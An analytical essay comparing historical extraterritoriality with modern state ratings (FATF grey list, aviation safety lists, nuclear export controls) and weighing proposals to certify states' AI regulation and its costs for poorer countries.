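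The commission met in Beijing in 1926, held 21 sessions and sent members to inspect courts and prisons. Most of the commissioners were lawyers trained in Western universities. The commission reported that China's parliament had properly enacted few of the country's laws and that China had no civil code, commercial code, bankruptcy code or patent law. It also found too few modern courts and unsatisfactory prisons. The commission was right about the civil code, because the republic had only drafts, although Tait Slys writes that it adopted a code soon after 1911. The complaint about courts was also fair, since China had roughly 450 million people and one modern court for every 3.2 million.

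The grounds for refusal had changed, however. In the nineteenth century, Western lawyers had objected to China's cruel punishments. Once China had removed many of those, the commission objected to the weakness of its central government. Warlords controlled much of the country in 1926, so this was a reasonable worry for a foreigner with a contract to enforce, but China could not fix it by drafting new legal codes.

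The Nationalist government, which took power in the late 1920s, provided what the commissioners had asked for. One Chinese scholar estimated that 95% of the civil code's provisions came from German and Swiss models. In 1937 China had one modern court for about every 1.1 million people. By then Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Portugal and Spain had agreed to give up their jurisdiction, in most cases once the other powers gave up theirs.

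In June 1931 British and Chinese negotiators completed a draft treaty that would have ended British jurisdiction in China, except in Shanghai and Tianjin, where it would have lasted some years longer. Japan invaded Manchuria three months later, and the British government shelved the draft.

Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in January 1943, although Chinese justice had not improved since 1937. Japan occupied the treaty ports, so the consular courts there had largely stopped working. The two governments wanted to keep China in the war, strengthen the Nationalists against the Communists and have a friend in Asia afterwards. They were also competing with Japan. Two days before they signed, Japan had agreed to end its own privileges in a treaty with the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing.

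The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, called extraterritoriality an anomaly that did not fit modern international practice, though this had been equally true in 1931. Later in 1943, the United States secured an exemption from Chinese criminal courts for its troops. Such exemptions are now common in allied countries, including rich ones, but Chinese officials would have had reason to question the timing.

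### Siam and Egypt: land, allies and a fixed date

Siam regained jurisdiction over foreigners partly by giving up territory. It ceded provinces in Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, and in return each power began to transfer some of its subjects to Siamese courts. Siam joined the Allies in 1917 and ended German and Austro-Hungarian rights. In 1920 the United States agreed to give up its jurisdiction, and the other powers followed in 1925–26. Under these treaties, consuls could still take a case out of a Siamese court until five years after Siam had put all its codes into force. Siam finished the codes in 1935 and signed new treaties in 1937–38 that ended the remaining privileges before the five years were up.

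Egypt, legally an Ottoman province, inherited the capitulations and by the 1860s had seventeen foreign authorities, each applying its own code. Its minister Nubar Pasha persuaded the powers to accept a single set of Mixed Courts, which opened in 1875. Foreign and Egyptian judges sat together and applied French-style codes to civil disputes between Egyptians and foreigners, or between foreigners of different nationalities. Consuls kept most criminal cases against their own nationals.

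The Mixed Courts met European standards because Europeans largely designed and staffed them. Meeting those standards did not bring equal treatment closer and may have delayed it, since foreigners had little reason to give up courts that suited them. The capitulations lasted another 62 years. Britain promised to help end them in its 1936 treaty of alliance with Egypt. It wanted the alliance partly because Italy had just conquered Ethiopia. The Montreux Convention of 1937 abolished the capitulations but kept the Mixed Courts for a twelve-year transition, and they closed on schedule in October 1949.

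### Were courts or power decisive?

Kayaoglu makes the strongest argument that legal reform mattered. In *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007), he compares Japan with China and concludes that Western states gave up their courts once the host had built a state-run legal system, and that neither power nor culture explains the timing. In his book, he adds the Ottoman case and looks for codes of law, courts covering the whole territory, and higher courts that can correct lower ones. With these in place, a foreign merchant could predict how a judge would treat a contract in Osaka as well as in Tokyo.

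The argument explains why Japan, which had a national court system by 1890, escaped extraterritoriality four decades before China, which had no such system then. It also fits the British draft of 1931, when China's new codes were arriving. Unlike the simplest military explanation, it does not predict that strong countries will free themselves first. China was desperately weak when it escaped in 1943, and Siam was no match for Britain or France when it did so in 1937.

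Kayaoglu makes several other points against explanations based on power. Extraterritoriality never extended to Latin America, small Western states enjoyed it, and the great powers cooperated over it instead of using it against one another. These are good reasons to think that ideas about civilization determined which states had to accept foreign courts. They are much weaker evidence about why the courts closed, because a government can adopt a privilege out of prejudice and drop it for strategic reasons.

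Berchtold finds that Kayaoglu's theory fits Japan best and has trouble explaining China because, as Kayaoglu concedes, China in 1943 was fighting for survival and the Allies were planning the post-war order. Berchtold concludes that each country had its own reasons and that a theory that leaves out strategy and culture is unsatisfactory. This seems right about when the capitulations ended. Turkey had won a war, and Britain wanted Japan's friendship, Egypt's alliance and China's help. In Siam, legal reform mattered most at the end, though Siam had handed over land earlier.

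Reform still mattered alongside strategy. All five governments had substantially reformed their courts before foreigners submitted to them, and none escaped capitulations through strength or friendship alone. Reform seems to have made ending capitulations acceptable to merchants and parliaments in the foreign powers, while war and diplomacy determined when ministers sought their approval. The reforms also benefited people who never dealt with foreigners, such as Chinese suspects, whom magistrates could no longer legally torture.

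### How far five cases can go

These five states are unusual because most countries with consular courts came under foreign control before it was clear whether legal reform would bring equal treatment. Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries where Britain had consular jurisdiction. It ended by negotiation in five of them: Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China. In the other eleven, including Tunisia, Madagascar, Korea and, by his classification, Egypt, it ended when a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Other states with consular courts there then gave up their claims to jurisdiction, as they did in Tunisia after France took over. By Kayaoglu's dates, British jurisdiction lasted an average of 87 years in the five countries that negotiated its end.

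Studying only the states that survived will make reform look more successful than it was. It also cannot isolate the effect of reform, since governments strong enough to build courts could usually build armies and attract allies too. A better test would be a country that reformed thoroughly and had nothing else to offer. The Ottoman Empire between 1856 and 1914 comes closest, and it did not win equal treatment, though its reforms were incomplete.

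The cases do show that the wording of the powers' conditions mattered. Britain could always find that "other considerations" stood in China's way, and nobody could make the powers hold the conference they had promised the Ottomans. Japan's treaty let Japan itself start the waiting period once its codes were in force, Siam's set a five-year limit, and Egypt's set an end date. All three countries got what their treaties promised, on time or early.

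The powers agreed to definite terms partly because they had already decided to give up their privileges, so the wording may have mattered less than the record suggests. It still protected Japan, Siam and Egypt in case the powers changed their minds. A state facing a test judged by other states would do well to ask for a published list of requirements and a deadline for the decision.

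## What ratings of states in finance, aviation and nuclear trade have done

When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts a country on its grey list for weak controls on money laundering, it gives the government a written list of reforms with a date for each. The Ottoman Empire never received such specific requirements. Researchers who propose certifying states' AI regulation have cited FATF as a model, along with US and EU ratings of foreign aviation regulators and the rules on who may buy nuclear technology. In all three systems, some governments judge others over a danger that crosses borders.

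### How a state gets on and off the grey list

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich governments founded FATF in 1989. It now has about forty members, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards, most of them through regional bodies. Officials from other governments grade each state on 40 rules, such as a requirement that banks report suspicious payments, and on 11 measures of how well the rules work in practice.

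The October 2024 version of the procedures published by FATF sets out what happens after a bad evaluation:

1. FATF opens a review if, for example, a state gets one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 of the 40 rules, or the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 practical measures. A state that refuses to take part or to publish its report also faces review.
2. The state usually has a year to fix its main faults.
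3. If faults remain, it agrees a plan with deadlines and a senior politician commits to it. FATF then names the state publicly.
4. When the state has finished the plan, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last.
5. FATF decides whether to remove it.

A state that won't commit to a plan, or makes too little progress on one, can be placed on a blacklist. In October 2026 the blacklist consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

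Algeria went through the process fairly quickly. In October 2024 it committed to a plan covering supervision of high-risk businesses, records of who really owns companies and reports of suspicious payments. By February 2026 it had substantially completed the plan, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Inspectors then visited, and FATF removed Algeria from the list in June, along with Namibia (FATF, 2026).

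Other African states waited longer to leave the list. Uganda spent four years on it and Burkina Faso four years and eight months, according to dates from the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, leaving 18 states on the list.

### What grey-listing costs

A grey listing carries no formal penalty. FATF doesn't require banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. Banks often react to a listing anyway. A New York bank that handles dollar payments for a bank in Kampala may earn little from the business and could face a huge fine if it lets criminals' money through. If Uganda is grey-listed, dropping the client may be cheaper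 than checking its payments more carefully.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated the effect using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Capital flows also respond to American interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and much else. Counting variations and interactions, the two researchers had 2,842 variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a method called double-selection lasso, which works in three steps:

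1. Find the control variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Find the control variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, including every control that either step selected.

The second step guards against the common mistake of blaming the grey list for money that was already leaving. Ignoring credit ratings would lead to this mistake if countries with falling ratings are more likely to be grey-listed.

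Kida and Paetzold found that quarterly capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a FATF listing (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% of GDP or slightly more. Uganda's economy produced roughly $40 billion a year when FATF listed it in 2020, so an average effect would have cut its inflows by about $760 million a quarter.

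That estimate is probably on the high side. It covers three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, long enough for other bad news to affect it. With one quarter on either side, the estimate falls to 4.8%. The domestic controls are also lagged by a year, so some of the estimated effect could come from a coup or a bank failure rather than the list. Grey-listing accounts for only 0.7% of the observations, though the result held when Kida and Paetzold used resampling to raise that share to about 2%.

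In the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy of Uganda's size, that would be $130 million to $260 million a quarter. They also compared flows immediately before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Slow economic decline would not cause a sudden drop on that date. But they tried to separate the effect of publication from anything banks did earlier in anticipation of a listing, so the full loss may be higher.

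Some earlier studies found little or no effect. One, which used records of international payments, found that the number of payments sent to a listed country fell by 7% to 10%, while payments out of the country did not change consistently. Overall, the evidence supports some loss of foreign money, but probably much less than 7.6% of GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of it after leaving the list. At those rates, a country that had been losing $200 million a quarter would still lose $60 million to $120 million a quarter after doing everything FATF asked. Banks that have closed accounts face fixed costs to reopen them.

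The same listing can also affect some countries more than others. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's and requires European banks to make extra checks. Only countries outside the EU can be on it, so although Bulgaria and Côte d'Ivoire left FATF's grey list at the same meeting, only Côte d'Ivoire had also been on the EU's list.

### The 2024 change for the poorest countries

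In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to ease the burden on the least developed countries, a UN category of 40-odd poor states. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits (FATF 2024). Wealthier countries are now more likely to be scrutinized, the reverse of nineteenth-century practice. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations, but that round began in 2024 and takes six years (FATF 2022), so it is too early to check the forecast.

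The protection for larger poor countries, such as Ethiopia, is weaker than FATF's announcement suggested. According to the announcement, FATF would not give priority to a least developed country unless members agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the October 2024 procedures, a least developed country above the $10 billion line avoids active review only if members agree that it does *not* pose one. Because FATF decides by consensus, a single objection that would have spared Ethiopia under the announcement's wording could instead expose it to review, though it would normally get two years to fix its faults instead of one. FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026.

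Rich countries are sometimes put on FATF's grey list. FATF added Kuwait in February 2026, and Monaco had been on it for about two years. But no G7 country has been on the modern grey list. Evaluators in 2016 gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but it had too few bad grades overall to qualify. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, welcomed the 2024 reform but said FATF should also apply higher standards to the financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows", according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

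### Has the grey list reduced money laundering?

Defenders have fairly good evidence that grey-listing changes laws and institutions. Algeria and Namibia carried out reforms that inspectors then checked in person, and pressure from banks gave their governments a reason to act quickly. FATF also argues that poor countries have the most to gain, because corruption and tax evasion take money that could pay for schools and hospitals.

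Evidence that the reforms reduce crime is much harder to find. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings do not show whether money laundering fell. Launderers hide what they do, so no one has reliable figures for how much laundering took place in a country before and after it was listed. More prosecutions might mean better policing or more crime. The cost to a listed country can be seen in its balance of payments, but the benefit, though plausible, has not yet been measured.

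### Why a sound airline can lose its routes

Each state licenses its own pilots and inspects its own airlines, so passengers depend on foreign governments for their safety. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other states must accept those licences if the standards behind them meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

In August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign regulators met those standards. Its programme assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines, "not the individual air carrier", according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*. A small team of experts usually spends about a week with the regulator, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. The team checks eight elements, including aviation law, the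 qualifications of technical staff, and the regulator's ability to get safety problems fixed. A country is placed in Category 1 if its regulator meets all eight and in Category 2 if it fails any of them.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh in Category 2 in April 2025. A Bangladeshi airline with new aircraft and a perfect record could not have used them to start flights to New York. It could have hired an aircraft and crew from an airline in a Category 1 country, but that is expensive. Rwanda, a low-income country, was in Category 1, so a poor state can pass.

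The EU's air safety list, which dates from 2006, can exclude either one airline or all the airlines that a state certifies. The European Commission updates it with advice from a committee of member states' experts (Euronews, 2026). In June 2026 the list banned 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate regulators, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026). The EU banned Air Tanzania alone in December 2024, and six months later it banned every airline certified in Tanzania.

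The EU sometimes makes exceptions for individual airlines. It put the Angolan airline TAAG on its list of banned airlines in 2007 and all other Angolan airlines in 2008, as the European Commission records, but in 2009 it let TAAG fly to Portugal again with certain aircraft. The FAA's rating leaves less room for such exceptions because it applies to the whole country.

### Lost routes and safer skies

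Many of the 126 banned airlines have never flown to Europe. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, the Commission can list such airlines to warn people who might fly with them elsewhere. Counting banned airlines therefore overstates how many routes were lost, though tour operators and aid agencies may avoid a listed airline even for domestic flights.

When a ban does restrict a country's airlines, foreign competitors can gain. Brussels Airlines flies to Kinshasa, but no Congolese airline may fly to Brussels, so a European company earns the fares in both directions. Mexico had a similar problem while it was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. As demand recovered from the pandemic, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not.

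The bans have a real safety justification. Congo had one of the worst accident records in the world when the EU imposed its ban. Indonesia offers the best evidence of improvement. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, after two fatal crashes early that year, then readmitted some from 2009 and lifted the last bans in June 2018. Over the second half of that period, ICAO's score for Indonesian oversight rose from around half of the required elements to about 80%. The Commission says countries tend to improve under scrutiny because they want to keep their airlines off the list.

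Indonesia might have improved without the ban, since its government also wanted to prevent crashes at home. Accident rates fell in most of the world over the same years, so a convincing test of the ban's effect would compare listed countries with similar unlisted ones. Getting off the list can also take a long time. The EU banned all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines in October 2006 and removed them from the list in June 2026, citing 20 years of progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

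The Indonesian case also raises the question of who checks the regulators that rate other states. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta and killed 189 people. Investigators blamed the aircraft's design, which the FAA had approved, as well as maintenance and crew errors. After a second crash, in Ethiopia, governments around the world grounded the 737 MAX, but none of them responded to the FAA's failure by barring American airlines as a group.

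### The nuclear treaty's two classes

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and no other state can unless the parties amend the treaty. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

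Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons get two promises in return. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but without a deadline. All parties recognise a right to peaceful nuclear technology and agree to help one another develop it, especially in developing areas. The IAEA gives such help, for example with cancer treatment and crop research.

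India stayed outside the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and in 1974 tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus what its members may sell and to whom. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a state outside the five unless the IAEA can inspect all of that state's nuclear activities.

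The Nuclear Suppliers Group never asked the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a mandate. Many developing countries have complained that the group allows a small number of states to put conditions on technology they were promised under the treaty. The group's defenders can answer that India's 1974 nuclear test showed why exporters needed stricter rules than those in the treaty.

### The exemption for India

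In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its main condition for India. According to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), members discussed an American draft in Vienna and adopted the statement by consensus. India could then buy nuclear technology and fuel for the civilian facilities it opened to the IAEA, while keeping its weapons and military reactors closed to inspectors.

India made real concessions in exchange for the waiver. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists a continued voluntary halt to nuclear tests, export rules in line with the group's own, and work towards a treaty to stop producing material for weapons. India also put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. But it did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and critics thought the whole system depended on that step.

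India's foreign minister, Mukherjee (2008), called it a "clean waiver" that would help meet the country's energy and development needs. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a disarmament group, said that the waiver violated the treaty's rules and deplored "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments that had objected (WILPF 2008). Arms Control Today noted that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were still supposed to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium. In 2011 the suppliers' group made treaty membership a condition for such sales.

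India won the exemption largely because the United States wanted closer relations with a large democracy and a growing market. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and has not joined the treaty, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Members had a strong safety reason to refuse, because A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But India had both a good record and something to offer Washington, so the episode can't show how the group would treat a state with an equally good record and less to offer.

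The broader system has probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to inspection. The treaty and export controls were only part of the cause, along with American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and the end of military rule in South America.

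### The six questions, asked of each system

| Question | Grey list | Aviation ratings | Nuclear trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged? | Whole states | A state's regulator, with consequences for all its airlines; the EU also judges single airlines | Whole states, by treaty status; inspectors check their facilities |
| Who judges? | About 40 members, by consensus | The FAA; the European Commission with experts from EU states | Suppliers, by consensus |
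| How definite are the criteria? | Numerical thresholds, but members can also nominate a state | Eight elements in the US; case-by-case judgment in the EU | A fixed date in the treaty; export rules that suppliers can waive |
| What can the judges withhold? | Nothing directly; banks and investors withdraw | New routes to the US; any flights to the EU | Reactors, fuel and related technology |
| Do insiders meet the test? | FATF grades its members and has listed some, but no G7 state | ICAO audits all states, but nobody rates the FAA as it rates others | The five keep their weapons and have not disarmed |
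| Does meeting it bring admission? | Yes, though only part of the money returns | Usually, sometimes after many years | To trade, yes; to the class of nuclear-weapon states, never |

Poorer states have the most influence over aviation standards, since nearly every state belongs to ICAO. But they have no vote on the two ratings based on those standards, because American officials decide one rating and European officials the other. Middle-income members of FATF, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, take part in its decisions. A Mexican official was its president until June 2026, and an Indian official has since become vice-president. But no low-income country belonged to FATF in 2025, and South Africa was the only African member. The suppliers' group likewise has members such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa but no low-income country.

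Since 2024, FATF has tried to widen participation by inviting a few non-members to take part as guests. They can explain how a rule works in their countries, but they do not become members. FATF invited Nigeria in July 2025, three months before taking it off the grey list (FATF, 2025). Kenya, still on the list in late 2025, has also been a guest, according to AML Intelligence.

### Appeals and help

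A state that disagrees with its FATF evaluation can comment on the drafts and argue its case in meetings. Once members have adopted the report, the state cannot start a review by itself. At least two other parties must raise the same concern, and the fault must be serious enough to threaten the credibility of the "FATF brand". This process protects FATF as well as the country it evaluated. A small state with few allies might not find two parties willing to raise its concern.

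The consensus rule can also keep a state on the list. If the officials who review a country disagree about whether it is ready to leave, and nobody higher up resolves the dispute, the country stays listed. If they agree that it is ready, FATF can overrule them only by consensus, so a single hostile government cannot block its removal.

Airlines are better protected in the EU, where they can see the evidence for a proposed ban, answer it in writing and in person before the Commission decides, and challenge a ban in the EU's courts. The FAA discusses its findings with a foreign regulator before lowering the safety rating of that regulator's country. Countries buying nuclear goods cannot appeal against the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since each exporting government can refuse to sell.

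The bodies that issue the ratings in all three systems also offer some help to the states they rate. The FAA sent experts to Mexico while the country was in Category 2, and Mexico regained Category 1 in just over two years. Kenya is a clear example of a poorer state meeting a published standard and gaining access it had been denied. It got its Category 1 rating in February 2017, after years of American technical assistance, and Kenya Airways began flying to New York in October 2018.

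Help is less useful when the obstacle is political. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China led the opposition, arguing that members should first agree on how to treat all states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan applied the same month and asked for criteria that any such state could meet. Members discussed the criteria for years without reaching agreement.

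## Would AI safety rules judge companies or whole states?

No AI law in force rates governments the way FATF or the FAA does, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would. It would certify states and leave companies to their national regulators. A state without a certificate could lose export markets and access to advanced chips.

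The twelve researchers, two of them from Microsoft, worried that states would compete by regulating less. A developer facing strict rules at home can lose customers to a careless rival abroad, and a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was trained.

They also had a practical reason to judge states. Inspectors of frontier developers learn valuable secrets, and Washington and Beijing would not want an international body's staff to take those secrets home. If national officials inspect the companies and the international body checks only the officials, fewer secrets cross borders. Poorer states might like this too, since foreign inspectors would not normally enter their companies.

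### How certification would work

The scheme has four basic steps and an optional fifth:

1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. It checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Participating states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. They can also refuse to export chips, models and other AI goods to those states.
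5. In a stricter version, a state gets a certificate only if its own law contains both refusals.

Governments often fail to punish one another for breaking agreements, because punishment also hurts the government that imposes it and each hopes that another will act. Under the stricter version, every member's law would already require the punishment, so a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

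The stricter version would also make poorer states enforce the rules against one another. If Ghana received a certificate and Togo did not, Ghana would have to reject Togolese software, although both belong to the African Continental Free Trade Area.

As one possible standard, the researchers suggest that states license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and the companies that carry out those runs. The training threshold is a tenth of the EU's, and a developer could reach it for $0.8 million to $1.6 million at the rental prices used earlier.

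The scheme's likely founders would fail this version of the test today. The EU lets developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, and the American order on frontier models rules out licensing. China comes closer, because companies there must file many public generative AI services with regulators before launch.

### A software exporter with no AI regulator

Suppose a lower-middle-income country sells $1 billion of software abroad each year. Participating states buy 60% of it, and half of those sales include some AI. The country has no AI law and no AI regulator, so the organisation refuses it a certificate. The import rule then puts $300 million of sales a year at risk. Even a company with excellent safety practices would lose those sales, much as a safe Bangladeshi airline cannot add flights to New York.

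A regulator costing $10 million a year, the average budget of the new safety institutes, would protect $300 million in annual sales. The government would have good reason to set one up, as Trager and colleagues intend. But passing a law, hiring staff and earning a certificate might take three years. Without a grace period, the industry would lose $900 million in sales during that time, and some customers would never come back.

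A smaller country with $20 million of software exports and the same proportions would have $6 million a year at risk, so a $10 million regulator would cost more than the sales it saved.

The import rule's effect depends on which states need a certificate, and Trager and colleagues word this in more than one way. In one version, every state in a product's supply chain needs a certificate, so a company in the example country would lose its European customers even if it had built its app on an American model. In another, only the state where a developer trained the AI needs one, so the same company could keep selling if the United States had a certificate. Most software companies in poorer states use models that others trained, so the second wording would protect most of the $300 million.

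### Safeguards for poorer states

Trager and colleagues anticipated the cost problem. Under their plan, the organisation could monitor companies for any state that asked. Its staff would do the technical work, while the home government would keep the power to punish companies. The state would not have to pay to build an agency, keep it up to date and protect its files from hackers. If twenty countries like the smaller one shared a $10 million monitoring service, each would pay $500,000 a year to protect $6 million of sales.

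They also want the governing board to include states without frontier AI, and propose regional quotas for staff. But they suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and consider starting with a small group that would expand later. States that joined later would face standards written by the first members, and might have little power to change them even as members.

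Some of the plan's other options would make a poorer state's position worse. To protect secrets, a frontier state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons for it, and a ministry in Dhaka might have to enforce a rule it could not evaluate. Members could also make trade conditional on some states letting the organisation, or "a leading state", monitor their companies directly. The researchers call this an "extraterritorial" use of law and expect it to be controversial. Consular courts in Shanghai mostly judged foreigners, whereas this option would have foreign officials inspect local companies in the companies' own country.

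Approval by an international body may not be enough either. Trager and colleagues cite Kyrgyzstan as a case where help worked. After a 2016 audit, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, and Kyrgyzstan resolved a significant safety concern. The EU nevertheless kept its ban on all Kyrgyz airlines until June 2026. It may have had good reasons, since resolving one concern doesn't mean meeting every standard. Still, a state or bloc with a large market can keep its own list whatever the international body decides, and Trager and colleagues expect some frontier states to run their own checks on AI as well.

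### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably allow the import and export restrictions. A government may restrict trade to protect life or safety if it does not discriminate arbitrarily. WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect controls based on agreed international standards to pass if they reduce the risks.

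The question about alternatives looks harder for a rule that judges states. An exporting country could argue that importers should test each product, whoever made it. Importers would answer that product tests cannot show how well a company protects its model from theft, or whether anyone in the exporting country would act on an accident report. Both arguments have some force, and a panel might accept the rule for frontier models but not for an accounting app.

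WTO treaties also let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and a small exporting state would find such measures difficult to challenge. Even winning a case might achieve little, because the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in 2019, so the losing government can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

A chip embargo needs fewer participants than an import ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in 2025) proposed an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check whether companies and data centres met them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. The embargo would therefore apply to a whole state, even though the evidence would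 come largely from companies.

Belfield argues that the agreement would need the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the chip supply chain. A state could not avoid the restrictions by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. Only about one in 400,000 chips would be restricted, so a ministry could still buy ordinary computers. But companies also use the restricted chips to run large models for many users, so a country might need them to host a national health assistant on its own servers, even if it never trained a frontier model.

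Belfield accepts that critics may see an unfair divide, as they do in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expects complaints from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He replies that American export controls already exist and that his agreement would at least give restricted states a way to regain access, since members could reassess a state that came into compliance. This defence works better for China, which would gain a route to chips it cannot now buy, than for Kenya. The American chip rule of November 2026 does not single out Kenya, so the agreement would add a condition for keeping the access it already has.

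The agency's likely membership makes this worse for Kenya. Belfield thinks it would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, at least at first. But he also gives it a duty to spread the benefits of frontier AI through training and computing infrastructure. If the agency neglected that duty, poorer states would face the inspections and the embargo without those benefits.

Proposals made in 2026 have mostly dropped the idea of penalising states. The appeal by Finland and Norway, Britain's Manchester Compact and Yoshua Bengio's licensing plan all put their requirements on developers or models. The American Diffusion Rule of 2025 classified whole countries, but it offered no certificate that a country could earn.

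### What present law judges

The $1 billion software exporter would face no such test under today's safety laws, which apply to models and companies rather than states. If one of its companies sold an app in Europe, the app would have to meet any applicable EU rules, but nobody would check whether the company's home country had an AI regulator.

One part of the EU's AI Act makes a company's options depend on its government, though it does not concern frontier models. For certain high-risk products, including some biometric systems, an independent body must check compliance before sale. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do this only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Even an excellent laboratory in Nairobi could not certify such products for Europe until Kenya had an agreement. A Kenyan developer could still sell in Europe by hiring a European body, though this would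 take more time and money.

Export controls, such as November's American chip rule, judge countries much more openly than safety laws do.

### A report card for 24 countries

Officials who wanted to judge whole states would now have a way to measure them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November and written by a group from Chinese institutions, grades how ready 24 countries are to manage frontier AI risks.

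The group searched public records up to 31 August 2026 for 130 facts, such as whether a regulator had penalised a particular AI product, and used them to grade each country S (the highest), A, B, C or D on 22 indicators. Each grade depends on particular combinations of facts, not on a total. On laws and policies, a country gets a C for having a national AI strategy and ethical principles. It gets an S only if it also has a general AI law, binding duties for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content and a penalty or ban on a specific product.

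| Income group | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13, including France, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States | Highest overall readiness |
| Upper-middle | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam | Well below the high-income group |
| Lower-middle and low | Egypt, Ethiopia, India | Similar overall to the upper-middle group, but weaker in technical testing and accountability |

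The three countries in the last group are a weak basis for conclusions about poorer states. On technical testing, for example, the group has twelve grades in total, so changing one grade moves its result by eight percentage points. India has a national AI programme and a huge software industry, so its grades are a poor guide to Ethiopia. The 24 countries did not include Kenya, Pakistan, Nigeria or Bangladesh.

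Rich countries did not do especially well on the measures closest to frontier safety. Only about a fifth of the 24 countries, or about five, had relatively stable arrangements (a grade of S or A) for controlling how companies deploy AI, so at least eight of the thirteen rich countries fell short. About a quarter of the 24 had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A strict entry test based on either measure would exclude most of the states likely to write the test.

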